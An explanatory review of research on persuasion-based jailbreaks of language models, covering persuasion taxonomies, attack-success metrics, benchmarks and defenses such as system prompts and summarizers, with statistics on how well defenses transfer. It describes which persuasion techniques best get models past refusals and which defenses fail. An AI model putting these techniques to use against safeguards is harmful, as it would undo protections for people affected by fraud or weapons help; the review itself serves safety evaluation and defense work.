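# Do defenses against one style of persuasion protect language models against others?

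## Persuasion techniques, jailbreaks and what it means for a defense to transfer

Companies train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Some jailbreaks are strings of gibberish. Others use ordinary persuasion, such as citing an authority, telling a sad story, or making a small request before the real one. Since 2024, several research groups have used persuasion techniques from social science to reword harmful requests and counted how often models comply. Some have also built defenses, but they have to work from a sample of techniques, and an attacker can use one outside that sample. So it is an open question whether a model that has learned to resist appeals to authority will also resist flattery or an invented deadline.

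### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of human writing. Developers then train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and on judgments about which of two answers is better. For a harmful request, the better answer in the training data is a refusal. Developers can turn the judgments into a reward signal (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or train the model directly on the pairs of answers (preference tuning, using direct preference optimization, or DPO). *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods as the usual route to alignment and adds that the resulting models can still produce unsafe content.

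In this procedure, the model learns to refuse from examples rather than from an explicit rule. Whether it also refuses a request worded unlike any of those examples depends on how well it generalizes, so transfer is already a problem before anyone adds a defense against persuasion.

Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, exploited that gap. They call a harmful request reworded with a persuasion technique a persuasive adversarial prompt (PAP). They guess that such prompts work because the training text is full of persuasion, and they point out that the word "persuasion" occurs over 1.5 million times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. The guess is reasonable, but this evidence for it is thin, because counting the word doesn't measure how often the text tries to persuade.

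### Two ways of counting success

The studies use two similar-sounding measures. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one permitted attempt succeeds. The compliance rate is the share of single conversations in which the model gives help it would normally refuse.

How far apart these can lie depends on the number of attempts. In the main experiment of Zeng and colleagues, one trial meant running through all 40 of their techniques, each in a fresh session, until a GPT-4 judge gave an answer the highest harmfulness score. They allowed ten trials per request, so up to 400 attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

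1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, at least one succeeds 33 percent of the time in 40 attempts and 98 percent of the time in 400. A model that refuses 99 times out of 100 can therefore have an attack success rate close to 100 percent, given enough attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, because all 400 are for the same request. Suppose a model never complies with nine out of ten requests and complies with the tenth on 10 percent of attempts. The average success rate per attempt is again 1 percent, but after 400 attempts at each request, the attack success rate is only 10 percent. Calculating either measure from the other requires knowing how successes are distributed across requests.

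Measuring attack success over many attempts can also hide the effect of a good defense. If a defense cuts success per attempt from 10 percent to 1 percent, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 400 attempts succeeds falls only from nearly 100 percent to about 98 percent.

A related mistake is to give persuasive prompts more attempts than plain ones. In *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025) scored each plain request on one prompt but counted the persuasive condition as a success if any of seven rewordings worked. For Vicuna, an open model, the success rate rose from 19.4 percent with plain requests to 71.7 percent with persuasive ones. Seven independent tries at 19.4 percent would reach 78 percent without persuasion, so this comparison cannot show that persuasion caused the increase.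 For Microsoft's Phi-4, the rate rose from 0.8 to 29.4 percent, while seven independent tries at the plain rate would reach only about 5 percent. Extra attempts can't explain that increase, but rewording of any kind, persuasive or not, might.

Ruling that out requires a matched control, a prompt similar to the persuasive one in length, tone and context but without persuasion. For example, if the aim is to get someone to quit smoking, the persuasive prompt might begin "I'm writing as your doctor" and the control "I'm writing as your neighbor." The lift is the difference between the two compliance rates, in percentage points. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) used this design, with 500 conversations for every combination of model, request, principle and prompt type.

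Attack success rate is useful for judging whether a patient attacker will eventually get through, but lift is a better measure of whether a technique has any effect. Success rates from different papers do not compare well, because the papers also define success differently. Zeng and colleagues count only the top score on a five-point scale, while Meincke and colleagues code answers as no, partial or full compliance.

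### The 40 techniques and the seven principles

Most of the studies draw on one of two lists of persuasion techniques. Zeng and colleagues compiled the longer one, which groups 40 techniques from psychology, communication research, sociology and marketing into 15 strategies. Their examples show someone trying to get a smoker to quit, and the examples here use the same scenario.

| Strategy | Techniques | Example |
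|---|---|---|
| Information-based | Evidence-based persuasion, logical appeal | "Smoking harms your heart, so it makes sense to stop." |
| Credibility-based | Expert endorsement, non-expert testimonial, authority endorsement | "Lung specialists recommend quitting." |
| Norm-based | Social proof, injunctive norm | "Most people in your office have quit." |
| Commitment-based | Foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face, public commitment | "Could you skip just the first one of the day?" |
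| Relationship-based | Alliance building, complimenting, shared values, relationship leverage, loyalty appeals | "We both want to see the kids grow up." |
| Exchange-based | Favor, negotiation | "If you stop, I'll cook for a month." |
| Appraisal-based | Encouragement, affirmation | "You finished a marathon. You can do this." |
| Emotion-based | Positive emotional appeal, negative emotional appeal, storytelling | "Think how good the stairs will feel." |
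| Information bias | Anchoring, priming, framing, confirmation bias | "Every pack you skip is money you keep." |
| Linguistics-based | Reciprocity, compensation | "It takes the edge off, you say. What else takes the edge off?" |
| Scarcity-based | Supply scarcity, time pressure | "The free course has two places left." |
| Reflection-based | Reflective thinking | "What would you like about not smoking?" |
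| Threat | Threats | "Quit or I'm moving out." |
| Deception | False promises, misrepresentation, false information | "You'll feel wonderful by tomorrow." |
| Social sabotage | Rumors, social punishment, creating dependency, exploiting weakness, discouragement | "Nobody will eat with you until you stop." |

Zeng and colleagues label the nine techniques in the last three strategies unethical and the other 31 ethical. Their preprint gives the number of strategies as 13, both in the text and at the head of a table that has 15 rows. The published version corrects the number to 15, but the old figure still appears elsewhere, for instance in Giarrusso and colleagues.

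The shorter list comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who co-wrote the study by Meincke and colleagues. His seven principles are tendencies in the person who receives a message. The last column below matches them to the 40 techniques by definition, not by name.

| Principle | The tendency | Example | Nearest of the 40 techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | People defer to credible experts and officials | "As your doctor, I'm asking you to quit." | Expert endorsement, authority endorsement |
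| Commitment | People act in line with what they have already said or done | "You told us in January that you'd stop." | Foot-in-the-door, public commitment |
| Liking | People help those they like | "You're always so good to talk to. Will you try?" | Complimenting |
| Reciprocity | People return favors | "I drove you to work all winter. Do this for me." | Favor |
| Scarcity | People value what is running out | "The clinic closes its list on Friday." | Supply scarcity, time pressure |
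| Social proof | People do what comparable others do | "Your whole team has quit." | Social proof |
| Unity | People favor those who share their identity | "We're family. Stop for us." | Alliance building, shared values |

A principle is a tendency rather than a kind of message, so a researcher can write it into a prompt in many ways. Meincke and colleagues found that effects varied a good deal with how they did this, and they warn against reading their results as a general ranking of the principles. Logical appeal, storytelling, reflective thinking and the deceptive techniques have no close counterpart among the seven principles. A defense built and tested only on Cialdini's principles could therefore look complete without having been tested on logical arguments.

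### Where the names mislead

"Reciprocity" is the most misleading shared term, because the two traditions use it for different things. For Cialdini it means returning a favor. Zeng and colleagues use it to mean adapting to the other party's way of speaking, so they list it under linguistics-based strategies. They list doing something for someone in the hope of a return separately, as "favor." Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, keep both entries, with one-line definitions, in a 42-item list adapted from Zeng and colleagues' 40.

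The term "authority" is nearly as ambiguous. Wei and colleagues define "authority endorsement" as citing a trustworthy source such as a major newspaper, and explicitly exclude experts in the field, who have their own entry. Cialdini's authority covers both. It also covers cases in which the authority makes the request, as the doctor does in the table, rather than being quoted by someone else.

Door-in-the-face means making a request so large that the other person will refuse it, then retreating to a smaller one. Zeng and colleagues classify it under commitment. *Persuasion Index* (2026), another framework for analyzing persuasive text, links it to reciprocity because the retreat is a concession that the other person feels obliged to match. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), which sorts charity-appeal dialogues into 41 strategies, groups the technique with commitment, but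 groups reciprocity with gifts and debts. The project page for *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* gives a playful example of door-in-the-face that says there is more to come but contains no large request.

These differences in naming can make a test of transfer misleading. Suppose a team builds a defense on the 40-technique list, leaves out "reciprocity," and then reports good results on Cialdini's reciprocity as protection against something new. If the team kept "favor" in the building set, the defense was already built on that technique under another name. The opposite error is as easy to make. A team might build a defense on the linguistic kind of reciprocity, find that it fails against favors, and wrongly conclude that it fails against the very technique it was built for.

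### Four kinds of transfer

A defense transfers when it protects against something its builders did not use to build it. This can be a request, a technique, an attack type or a model, and transfer to one is weak evidence of transfer to the others.

Transfer to new requests, where the techniques stay the same and only the harmful content changes, is the least demanding kind. A defense without it has only memorized its training cases, so nearly every study tests for it. A good result shows that the defense recognizes a technique it was trained on when the harmful content is new.

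To test transfer to held-out techniques, the builders of a defense reserve some techniques for testing only. This comes closest to the situation of a deployed model, whose users can choose any technique. The test is harder when the held-out techniques differ more from those used to develop the defense. Expert endorsement and authority endorsement are similar, so a defense developed against one is already partly prepared for the other. Holding out a whole strategy, such as all five relationship-based techniques, makes the test much harder.

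Giarrusso and colleagues sort jailbreaks into seven families, only one of which is persuasion. The others include role play, claims of administrator privileges, disguised spelling and prompts that overload the model with distracting material. A defense can work well against these attacks and still miss a new persuasive appeal, because a filter that removes gibberish may not detect flattery. The categories also overlap. Giarrusso and colleagues classify requests presented as academic research under impersonation and fictional scenarios, while some of the sample prompts that Zeng and colleagues label "logical appeal" claim an academic purpose. Whether a prompt tests a new technique or a new attack type can therefore depend on the paper's classification.

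Transfer to other models means different things for different defenses. A filter that rewrites prompts can run in front of any model, and it transfers if the new model refuses the rewritten jailbreaks. Preference tuning changes the weights of one model, so only the training method can transfer, and the new model has to be trained with it.

Papers often show one kind of transfer and leave readers with the impression of another. For example, Zeng and colleagues tuned a summarizer to reduce a persuasive prompt to its bare request before the target model sees it. They tested it on new requests, on two other attack types and with three target models, but they did not set aside any persuasion technique for the test. Readers can easily mistake the finding that it also stops other attacks for evidence that it stops other kinds of persuasion.

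### A transfer ratio

It helps to have one number for transfer to held-out techniques. Let B₀ and B₁ be the success rate before and after the defense on the techniques that went into building it, and H₀ and H₁ the same rates on held-out techniques. Then

transfer ratio = [(H₀ − H₁) / H₀] ÷ [(B₀ − B₁) / B₀]

The ratio is the proportional fall on held-out techniques divided by the proportional fall on the others. A ratio of 1 means protection carries over fully, 0 means none of it does, and a negative ratio means the defense has made the held-out techniques work better.

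In an invented example, a team builds a defense using 30 persuasion techniques and holds out ten others for testing. Compliance drops from 60 to 12 percent on the 30, a proportional fall of 80 percent, and from 40 to 24 percent on the held-out ten, a fall of 40 percent. The ratio of the two falls is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so about half the protection transfers. Comparing the drops in percentage points (16 against 48) would give a ratio of one third, which would understate the transfer merely because the held-out techniques were weaker to begin with.

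The ratio should be reported with the two reductions it compares, because a defense that lowers attack success by only 5 percent on both sets scores a perfect 1 but is close to useless.

Attack success rates cause a further problem if the two sets differ in size. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a defense cuts the chance that an attempt succeeds from 5 to 1 percent for every technique, and that testers make one independent attempt with each of 35 building techniques and each of five held-out ones. The attack success rate falls from 83 to 30 percent on the first set and from 23 to 5 percent on the second. That gives a ratio of about 1.2, which makes the defense look more effective against the held-out techniques when it is equally effective against both sets. Using compliance rates, or making the same number of attempts on each set, avoids this problem.

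A high ratio can also come from a model that now refuses more often in general. Suppose compliance with persuasive prompts falls from 55 to 35 percent, while compliance with their matched controls falls from 35 to 15 percent. The model refuses more often, but the lift from persuasion is still 20 points.

In the extreme case, a model that refuses everything brings attack success to zero on both sets and gets a ratio of exactly 1. Only testing with harmless requests reveals this failure. Zeng and colleagues trained their summarizer on 50 harmless instructions as well as 50 persuasive prompts, because training on attacks alone would have taught it to find a harmful request in every input. Tests need the same balance, and some of the harmless requests should include persuasive appeals, since people also mention their doctor or a deadline when they want ordinary help. A defense that refuses any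 request mentioning a deadline would pass a test whose harmless requests were all plain questions.

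## The first scan of 40 techniques and the benchmarks built on its top five

Many tests of persuasion on language models use techniques from one experiment. Zeng and colleagues ran their 40 techniques against a single model, the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and ranked them by how often they worked. Later researchers mostly used only the top-ranked techniques. A defense that does well on their tests has therefore been tested only against the techniques that worked best on one model, which is now more than three years old.

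### The broad scan

OpenAI's usage policy at the time listed 14 categories of forbidden use, among them fraud, malware, political campaigning and unlicensed legal advice. Zeng and colleagues split each category into three and had GPT-4 write one harmful request for each part, which gave them 42 requests. They then trained a copy of GPT-3.5 to do the rewording. Its training set held three examples of each technique, and all 120 examples reworded the same request. The trained model could nevertheless apply the techniques to requests it had never seen, so on the attacking side, at least, transfer to new requests came cheaply. It wrote 20 variants for every pairing of request and technique:

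14 categories × 3 requests × 40 techniques × 20 variants = 33,600 prompts

In a quality check, 92.9 percent of the prompts applied the intended technique, and fewer than 10 percent overlapped with other methods such as fictional scenarios.

Here too, an answer counted as a success only if the GPT-4 judge gave it the top harmfulness score, so an answer with some harmful detail could score 4 out of 5 and be recorded as a refusal. The scan's figures are compliance rates. The paper is better known for its attack success rates of 92 percent and more, which come from the main experiment, where each request got up to 400 attempts.

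GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests, but persuasive versions got through in all 14 categories. Logical appeal and authority endorsement worked best, with success rates above 60 percent in some categories, while threats worked poorly. The model was most vulnerable to requests involving fraud and illegal activity, and held up better against those involving hate, harassment and violence. Zeng and colleagues suggest this may be because existing guidelines on toxic language define the latter categories more clearly, which makes them easier to train against.

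The low-ranked techniques sometimes worked, so even a weak technique can succeed over many attempts. For their follow-up experiment, Zeng and colleagues drew 230 successful prompts from the scan and balanced them across techniques, which would have been hard if some techniques had never worked.

The scan is less precise than its size suggests. Each combination of technique and category had 60 prompts, but these were 20 variants of only three requests. With 60 independent prompts, a success rate of 60 percent would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Variants of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, however. If ρ is the correlation between them, the 60 prompts carry as much information as

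60 / (1 + 19ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.3, an assumed value, that is about nine prompts, and the margin grows to 32 points. The overall ranking is on firmer ground because each technique's average draws on all 42 requests. Even there, the same assumption gives a margin of about 8 points for a technique that succeeds 30 percent of the time. Threats probably are weaker than logical appeal, but the difference between the fifth technique and the sixth could easily be chance.

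The single-message format also put some techniques at a disadvantage. Foot-in-the-door, for example, needs an earlier, smaller request to build on. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for foot-in-the-door and for their linguistic kind of reciprocity, and they leave open whether a longer conversation would make these techniques stronger or make the model more cautious.

### Why the topic matters

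How well a technique worked depended on what the request was about. Logical appeal was highly effective for requests for unlicensed legal advice and less so for political campaigning. Negative emotional appeal, which uses guilt, fear or anger, did better on political campaigning than on legal advice.

Statisticians call this an interaction. Writing p for the success rate of a technique on a topic, its size is

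[p(logic, law) − p(emotion, law)] − [p(logic, politics) − p(emotion, politics)]

The interaction is zero if logic has the same advantage over emotion on both topics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that logic succeeds 60 percent of the time on law and 25 percent on politics, while emotion succeeds 20 percent of the time on law and 40 percent on politics. Logic's advantage is 40 points on law and −15 on politics, so the interaction is 40 − (−15) = 55 points. Logic has the higher average, 42.5 percent against 30, so a defender who can block only one technique would choose logic. But blocking logic doesn't help on political requests, because emotion was already the better attack there.

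The pattern that Zeng and colleagues describe fits this example, but it would also fit a milder case in which logical appeal stays ahead on both topics, by a smaller margin on politics. They conclude that developers cannot solve the problem by blocking certain techniques. This is convincing for a filter that works from a list, partly because a filter against logical appeal would block many ordinary requests in which people give reasons and cite sources for harmless purposes.

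The broad scan tested no defenses, so the conclusion is not evidence about whether they transfer between techniques. A filter built to recognize only listed techniques cannot transfer to others. But a model trained on a few techniques might learn something more general, such as judging a request by what it asks for and ignoring the reasons that come with it.

The interaction also makes the ranking depend on the mix of topics. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) tested 56 models on 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, including legal advice, which most of the models gave freely. GPT-3.5 refused the plain legal requests in the broad scan, but a model may need less persuasion to comply on a topic that developers restrict so loosely. If topics like this one account for part of logical appeal's high average, a set of requests with more political campaigning and less law might have produced a different top five.

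### From 40 techniques to five

*HarmBench* (2024), a framework for comparing attacks and defenses on the same requests, was among the first to shorten the list of 40 techniques. One of its many attacks, "PAP-top5," uses the five persuasion techniques that ranked highest in the broad scan's chart.

One of its test models was the same June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which makes it a partial replication, but its results did not match the earlier ones. On that model, persuasive prompts using the five best techniques succeeded 15.4 percent of the time, while plain requests succeeded 21.3 percent of the time. Across all the models, the average was 16.6 percent with persuasion and about 25 percent without it.

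The most likely explanation is the rewording. Zeng and colleagues had withheld their trained rewriting model for safety reasons, so the *HarmBench* team gave examples to Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, and had it write the prompts. The team acknowledges that replacing closed models can weaken an attack. The requests also differed, since some asked for copyrighted text or came with background material. But with those removed, persuasion still scored lower than plain requests on GPT-3.5, at 10.8 percent against 16.5 percent. A clumsy rewording can lose the request or make it sound more suspicious, so a low score for "logical appeal" may reflect poor rewording more than the target model's resistance.

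*SORRY-Bench* produced the opposite result a few months later. It rewrites each of its 440 requests in 20 ways, five of which are persuasion techniques: logical appeal, authority endorsement, misrepresentation, evidence-based persuasion and expert endorsement. That makes 2,200 persuasive prompts. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o complied with 30 percent of the plain requests. Logical appeal raised that rate by 60 percentage points and misrepresentation by 65.

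The other rewritings change the wording without using persuasion, so they serve as a rough control, though not a matched one. For GPT-4o, the most effective style change was using technical terms, which added 19 points, so rewording alone doesn't explain the jump. Persuasion didn't have the largest effect on every model. Mistral 7B complied with 67 percent of plain requests, and role play added 30 points, more than any of the five persuasion techniques.

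Even among the top five, the order from the broad scan did not hold. Misrepresentation beat logical appeal on six of the eight models that *SORRY-Bench* tested with these prompts. Evidence-based persuasion did worse than logical appeal on all eight, and it added nothing on OpenChat 3.5. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures do not describe current systems, but they show that a ranking from one model can fail to hold on others.

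Some later work also used only the techniques reported as most effective. Ke, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models*, trained an attacking model on what they call the five most effective techniques, although they name only four: logical appeal, authority endorsement, misrepresentation and evidence-based persuasion. All four are also in *SORRY-Bench*. The attacker revised its prompts over four rounds, and they reported final success rates between 68 and 90 percent, again on older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) describes the persuasion attack as a method with 40 techniques but uses only logical appeal, on the grounds that it had the highest success rate in the original paper.

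In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) reworded 200 requests from *HarmBench* once with each of the top five techniques and added prompts from other attack methods. They then filtered for strength again by testing all the prompts on four small open models and keeping those that worked on the most models. The 500 prompts in the resulting single-turn benchmark succeeded 81.8 percent of the time, averaged over ten other models. Before this second filter, the persuasive prompts alone had averaged 69.9 percent, compared with 18.4 percent for plain requests and about 50 percent for each of the three other single-turn attacks.

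This is good evidence that the top techniques still worked on models released well after GPT-3.5. It also shows how much depends on execution, since prompts labeled "top five" averaged 16.6 percent in *HarmBench* and 69.9 percent here. The models and judges differed, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is too wide to treat either figure as the strength of the techniques themselves. The second filter has a serious drawback for measuring defense transfer, because it favors prompts that beat undefended models and a technique that works only occasionally is unlikely to be included.

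*PsychoSafe* (2026), which concerns refusals informed by psychology, still tests how well refusals hold up against the five techniques used in *SORRY-Bench*. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) instead includes 50 persuasive rewordings drawn from the original taxonomy. Spread over 40 techniques, 50 prompts would leave most techniques with only one, which is enough for an overall score but far too few to show which techniques a model resists.

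### How the judge affects the ranking

A ranking of techniques also depends on the judge that decides whether an attack worked. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared automated judges with human raters in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 plain requests and a grader that gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by how specific and convincing it is. The tester chooses which jailbreaks to apply to the requests, so a StrongREJECT test covers persuasion only if those jailbreaks include it.

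*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* compared automated judges with human raters, using 17 jailbreaks from social media and earlier papers and 1,361 answers rated by people. It scored each judge on how closely its ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. A search for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" scored −0.39, and a GPT-4 judge with a harmfulness scale scored 0.16. The classifier from *HarmBench* scored 0.82, and the two versions of the StrongREJECT grader scored 0.85 and 0.90.

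The negative figure means that people tended to give the lowest ratings to the jailbreaks that scored highest on a phrase search. Souly and colleagues' explanation is that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make its answers less competent. A phrase search counts a vague or incoherent answer as a success as long as it contains no apology. The same error can occur with persuasive prompts. *SORRY-Bench* describes answers to them that list points and look like compliance but don't do what the request asked.

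Ke and colleagues used this kind of phrase search, so their success rates could include many useless answers. They also report that the prompts drifted from the original request after the fourth round, which a search for apologies cannot detect. The broad scan's scoring is better. It used a GPT-4 judge but counted only the top score, which should exclude most empty answers, whereas the poor figure in Souly and colleagues comes from the whole scale. Earlier work had also found good agreement between that judge and human annotators (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, nobody has checked the ranking of the 40 techniques against human ratings, and every test that uses the top five depends on that ranking.

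### What the top five leave out

The top five techniques are an eighth of the list, but they overlap, so they cover less of its range than that fraction suggests. Logical appeal and evidence-based persuasion are the only two techniques in the information-based strategy. Expert endorsement and authority endorsement both lend a claim credibility. Misrepresentation belongs to the deceptive strategies, but in the sample that Zeng and colleagues print, the user claims professional expertise, so it is also close to an appeal to authority. Wei and colleagues instead list "authority impersonation" as a separate technique and reserve "misrepresentation" for distorting a real piece of evidence.

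The five therefore come from three of the 15 strategies. Only one of Cialdini's seven principles, authority, has a close counterpart among them. The other six are commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof and unity. Giarrusso and colleagues chose the kinds of persuasion they considered most relevant to jailbreaks, and their selection is wider. They have one group for logic and evidence and another for authority and norms, but they add three more: emotion, reciprocity and commitment; urgency and scarcity; and manipulation and coercion.

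Emotional appeals are the oddest omission. Zeng and colleagues open their paper with the "grandma exploit," a well-known jailbreak from Reddit, as an example of how persuasion works on a model, and they classify it as an emotional appeal. They also say that emotional appeals are more popular than some of the other techniques, and that their design, which uses the same number of prompts for each technique, may not match what people do. The ranking measures how well a technique worked when a trained model wrote the prompt, but the risk to a deployed model also depends on how often users try it.

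There are sensible reasons to test only the strongest techniques. Using all 40 would increase the persuasive prompts in *SORRY-Bench* from 2,200 to 17,600 for every model, and *SORRY-Bench* already limited the rewritten prompts to a subset of models to save computation. Five strong techniques are enough to show that an undefended model is vulnerable.

The argument fails for testing a defense because a defense can change which techniques work best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that logical appeal works 50 percent of the time and emotional appeal 20 percent. A team trains its model against the top five, and logical appeal falls to 5 percent while emotional appeal stays at 20. A benchmark with only the top five would show a 90 percent reduction, but the attacker would switch to emotional appeal, now the stronger technique. The transfer ratio is zero, but nobody could calculate it from this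 benchmark because it doesn't test emotional appeals.

Holding out one or two of the five techniques doesn't test transfer well, because each closely resembles another of the five. Good results wouldn't show whether a defense transfers from arguments and credentials to flattery or favors, which is the harder case.

A benchmark could cover all 40 techniques with the same 2,200 prompts by pairing each of the 440 requests with five techniques, drawn evenly from the full set. Every technique would then have 55 prompts, each with a different request, whereas the broad scan had 60 prompts on three requests for each technique and topic. A sample of 55 prompts is too small to separate techniques of similar strength, but large enough to show if a defense had cut the success rate of logical appeal to 5 percent and left that of emotional appeal at 50 percent. Techniques such as foot-in-the-door would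 still need a test with more than one message.

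## System prompts and summarizers as defenses in the 40-technique study

Benchmarks limited to five techniques cannot test a defense against the other 35. Zeng and colleagues tested their defenses with an attacker that could use all 40. They ran ten defenses on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the best one cut the attack success rate on GPT-4 from 92 to 2 percent. They also found that the defenses they had designed for persuasion stopped other jailbreaks, which they describe on their project page as "effective protection against a spectrum of other attacks." The results support much of that claim, but they don't show whether protection against some persuasion techniques extends to others.

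### The ten defenses

Seven of the ten defenses are older, general-purpose methods. Paraphrasing has ChatGPT reword the prompt before the target model receives it, and retokenizing breaks the prompt's words into unusual fragments. Either can disrupt a jailbreak that depends on an exact string of characters, but a persuasive prompt depends on its meaning, which survives both. In a sample from Zeng and colleagues, the paraphrase repeats the whole emotional appeal in other words, retokenizing scatters spaces through it, and GPT-4 complies with both versions.

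Four of the older methods make random edits. Rand-Drop deletes about 30 percent of the prompt's tokens (word fragments) and repeats this 20 times to see how the answers change. Rand-Insert, Rand-Swap and Rand-Patch are variants of a defense called SmoothLLM, which makes ten copies of the prompt, alters up to a fifth of each, and checks whether the model refuses them. A gibberish jailbreak tends to stop working after a few such changes, which makes it detectable. But a persuasive prompt, such as a sad story, keeps its meaning despite typing errors. RAIN, the last of the older methods, has a model judge whether an answer is harmful from the answer alone.

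Zeng and colleagues designed the other three defenses to counter persuasion. The first is a system prompt, an instruction the developer places before the conversation, which tells the model that "you are not easily persuaded, and you know what is right and wrong." The second is an untuned summarizer, in which GPT-4 states the core question of each incoming prompt and the target model receives only that question. The third is a tuned summarizer. They trained GPT-3.5 on persuasive prompts paired with the plain requests behind them, and on harmless instructions paired with summaries from the untuned version.

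The table shows attack success rates on 50 harmful requests. The last column gives GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers a judge model grades from 1 to 10.

| Defense | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | MT-Bench (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Paraphrasing | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Retokenizing | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| Rand-Drop | 82% | 84% | 80% | – |
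| RAIN | 60% | 70% | 88% | – |
| Rand-Insert | 92% | 88% | 86% | – |
| Rand-Swap | 92% | 76% | 80% | – |
| Rand-Patch | 92% | 86% | 84% | – |
| System prompt | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Untuned summarizer | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Tuned summarizer | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

SmoothLLM's random edits hardly helped, and none of its three variants changed the attack's success rate on Llama 2. Paraphrasing and retokenizing worked much better on Llama 2 than on GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a stronger model understands altered text better, so altering the text protects it less. The system prompt worked well on GPT-3.5, but the attack still succeeded for 38 percent of requests on GPT-4.

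The gap between the two summarizers is the most informative result in the table. Let k be the share of prompts whose persuasive framing survives the summary, q the success rate when it survives, and p₀ the success rate of plain requests. Then

success rate = k × q + (1 − k) × p₀

If plain requests never succeed and surviving framing works as well as it did without a defense, q is 92 percent on GPT-4. Then k is about 0.02 for the tuned summarizer and 0.5 for the untuned one, meaning that GPT-4's own summaries left the persuasion in place half the time. This is plausible because a user's excuse for asking can easily look like part of the core question. The tuned summarizer learned from examples in which the correct summary was always the blunt request. In the printed sample, it reduced a long, worried appeal for general background to a one-line harmful request, which GPT-4 refused.

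Under the formula, even a perfect summarizer can only lower the success rate to p₀, so the target model still has to refuse the plain request.

### The cost in usefulness

The tuned summarizer lowered GPT-4's MT-Bench score by 2.32 points, about a quarter. The untuned one lowered it slightly more, so the loss probably comes from summarizing itself, which can remove the length, format or background details that the user specified. When Zeng and colleagues put the tuned summarizer in front of two Claude models, their scores fell similarly, from 8.31 to 6.04 and from 8.10 to 6.03. The system prompt lowered GPT-4's score by only 0.12 points.

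The study concludes that the system prompt is the better choice for GPT-3.5, where it already cuts attack success to 12 percent. However, the study's table shows that the usefulness scores behind this advice come from GPT-4, so the advice assumes that the system prompt would reduce GPT-3.5's usefulness just as little. The choice is harder for GPT-4, because 38 percent of attacks still succeed with the system prompt, while the more effective summarizer makes the model's answers less useful.

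MT-Bench consists of ordinary questions, so it doesn't measure how often a defense makes a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The tuned summarizer could do badly on a test of this, because the context it removes is sometimes true and relevant. For example, someone might explain that they have lost the key to their own garden shed and ask how to open the lock. If the summarizer reduces this to "how to open a lock without the key," the model might refuse, because the request no longer mentions that the shed is theirs.

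A defense can avoid some of this loss by using the summary only to check the request and having the model answer the original prompt. Later defenses take similar approaches. *Intention analysis*, a method that *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) includes among its baselines, has the model state the intention behind a request, then answer the request itself with that statement in view. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DOUBTPROBE*, break a prompt into a structured outline, rebuild it from the outline alone and look for missing content. They also check the original prompt separately. If the prompt passes both checks, the user receives the model's answer to the original. Their system refused about 2 percent of harmless requests, averaged over two benchmarks, but they did not test it on persuasive adversarial prompts.

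*SecurityLingua* (2025) is more like the summarizer, since it compresses a prompt to expose its hidden intention. Its stated rationale is that jailbreaks rely on noisy tokens, which compression removes. This explanation fits gibberish better than persuasion, where the misleading words are meaningful.

### How much 50 requests can show

The test used 50 requests, so the 2 percent success rate on GPT-4 is a single success. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.05 to 10.6 percent.

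The tuned summarizer's lead over the system prompt (1 successful attack versus 19) is too large to be chance. The system prompt's lead over the untuned summarizer (19 versus 23) could easily be chance. The evidence for a difference between paraphrasing and the system prompt is stronger than in the second case but weaker than in the first. On GPT-4, their intervals for attack success are 45 to 74 percent and 25 to 53 percent, which overlap slightly. All the defenses faced the same 50 requests, so comparing them request by request would be more precise, but the paper does not give the results needed to do this.

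Small differences between good defenses need many more requests. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10 and 20 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, the approximate number per condition is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

or about 200. With 50 per condition, the chance of detecting the difference is below 30 percent. The same calculation applies to a test of transfer between techniques. If a defense lets through 10 percent of prompts that use familiar techniques and 20 percent of those that use held-out ones, showing this would take about 200 prompts of each kind, ideally each with a different request. That is a small number next to the 33,600 prompts of the broad scan. Recent tests are also much larger. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran its persuasion attack on 7,826 harmful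 requests for one model, although its version of the attack also includes role play.

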